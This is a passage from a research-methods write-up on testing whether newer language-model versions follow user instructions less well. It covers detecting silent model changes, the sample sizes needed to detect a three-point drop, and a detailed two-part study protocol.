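Researchers need to know which models they compared. Once a company retires a snapshot, outsiders can still rescore its saved answers with a better judge, but they can't send it new prompts, so researchers have to run the crossed experiment while both versions are available. Jahani and colleagues ran all their replays in the same period on the same infrastructure, so that an unannounced change to either model would not be mistaken for an effect of the prompts.

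A snapshot may change even if its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to check. Every hour, the method sends the model the single letter "x" and requests one token of reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the method compares the average of 24 hourly readings with the average of the next 24. It reports a change only when the difference is both large in absolute terms and far outside the usual variation for that API.

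Over more than four months, they tracked 189 interfaces and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models run by various hosts. They found none in 19 OpenAI interfaces, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT‑4o, which they tracked between June and December 2025. That does not rule out the change other researchers suspected in the same snapshot in mid-2026. A year of hourly checks costs about 14 cents at GPT‑4.1's prices. But only 23% of the interfaces they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, return the probabilities the method needs. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

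Where an interface returns only text, a tester can compare samples of answers instead. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether two sets of answers could come from the same model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on resellers of well-known models and found a reseller whose "GPT‑5" differed from the official version. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a model is the official one, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

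A failed test also needs careful interpretation. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) notes that honest providers also change a model's output through sampling settings and default system prompts. These changes make fraud harder to detect, but both kinds are relevant to a study of steerability.

Text that users don't see can change a result substantially. GPT‑4 normally rewrites a user's prompt for DALL‑E 3 without showing the new version. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, this rewriting removed 58% of DALL‑E 3's advantage over the older model, because it added details and changed what people had asked for. Anyone who compared only the two products would have wrongly blamed the image model for this loss. Testers should therefore run the same prompts through the API and the consumer product. A drop that appears only in the product points to the system prompt, routing or memory.

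### How many prompts a three-point drop requires

Suppose adherence falls from 90% to 87%. With separate sets of prompts for the two versions, the number needed for each is

$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.090+0.113)}{0.03^2}\approx 1{,}770$$

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

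A replay needs fewer, because each prompt serves as its own comparison. What matters is the share of prompts on which the two versions disagree, written $\psi$:

$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big[\psi-(p_1-p_2)^2\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If 6% of prompts go from pass to fail and 3% from fail to pass, $\psi$ is 0.09 and the replay needs about 780 prompts.

An imperfect judge raises both numbers. The table uses the error rates of Canaverde and colleagues' judge and treats its errors on different answers as independent.

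| Design | Scored by an exact program | Scored by the imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, number for each version | 1,770 | 3,870 |
| Same prompts on both versions | 780 | 2,870 |

Several prompts from one person also provide less information than the same number from different people. With $m$ prompts per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the study needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many prompts as it would with one per person. Five prompts per person and a correlation of 0.1 raise the requirement by 40%, so the replay with the imperfect judge needs about 4,000 prompts from 800 people.

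### A complete study protocol

Outsiders can run the first part, provided they start before the old version disappears.

1. Publish the plan in advance: the two snapshots, the request types, the scoring rules and the smallest drop that would matter, such as three points.
2. Check the identity of both models every hour throughout the study, and discard comparisons that span a suspected change.
3. Collect about 4,000 prompts from 800 people, with extra weight on harsh tones, unpopular arguments and odd styles. Public logs such as WildChat can supply some of them, though people wrote those prompts for much older models.
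4. Run every prompt on both versions in random order, through the API and through the consumer product. Have a judge that doesn't know the version score the answers, and have people check a sample from each.
5. Recruit about 1,000 people for the crossed experiment and assign them at random to the old or the new version. Give each person five briefs whose results a program can check, then run the final prompts on both.
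6. Report the results for at least two user mixes, the old one and the current one.
7. To test the claim about cause, repeat the steering tests on the public Tülu 3 checkpoints from before and after preference tuning.

The second part needs a developer's cooperation.

1. Train a copy of each version without the preference stage, and keep everything else the same.
2. Assign consenting users at random to the old version, the new version or one of the two copies for at least a month. Use one system prompt, and turn off routing between models.
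3. Score a random sample of each group's conversations for adherence, then run prompts from every group on all four models.
4. Ask the same users for ratings every month, and include answers from a frozen model to measure any change in their standards.
5. Tune one checkpoint on early users' feedback and on late users' feedback, with several runs of each, and give the results the same steering tests.
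6. Let outside researchers see the results before the company decides whether to publish them.

The researchers should also agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Adherence falls in the logs, but not in the replay or after reweighting | The user mix changed |
| The replay falls on old prompts but not on new ones | Users need to rewrite their prompts |
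| The replay falls in the product but not through the API | The system prompt, routing or memory is responsible |
| The replay falls on old and new prompts, through both routes | The new model is harder to steer, for whatever reason |
| The full version scores lower than the copy without preference tuning | Preference tuning reduces steerability in that version |
| That gap is wider in the new version than in the old one | The harm from preference tuning is growing from version to version |
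| Late feedback produces a less steerable model than early feedback | The change in users acted through the tuning |
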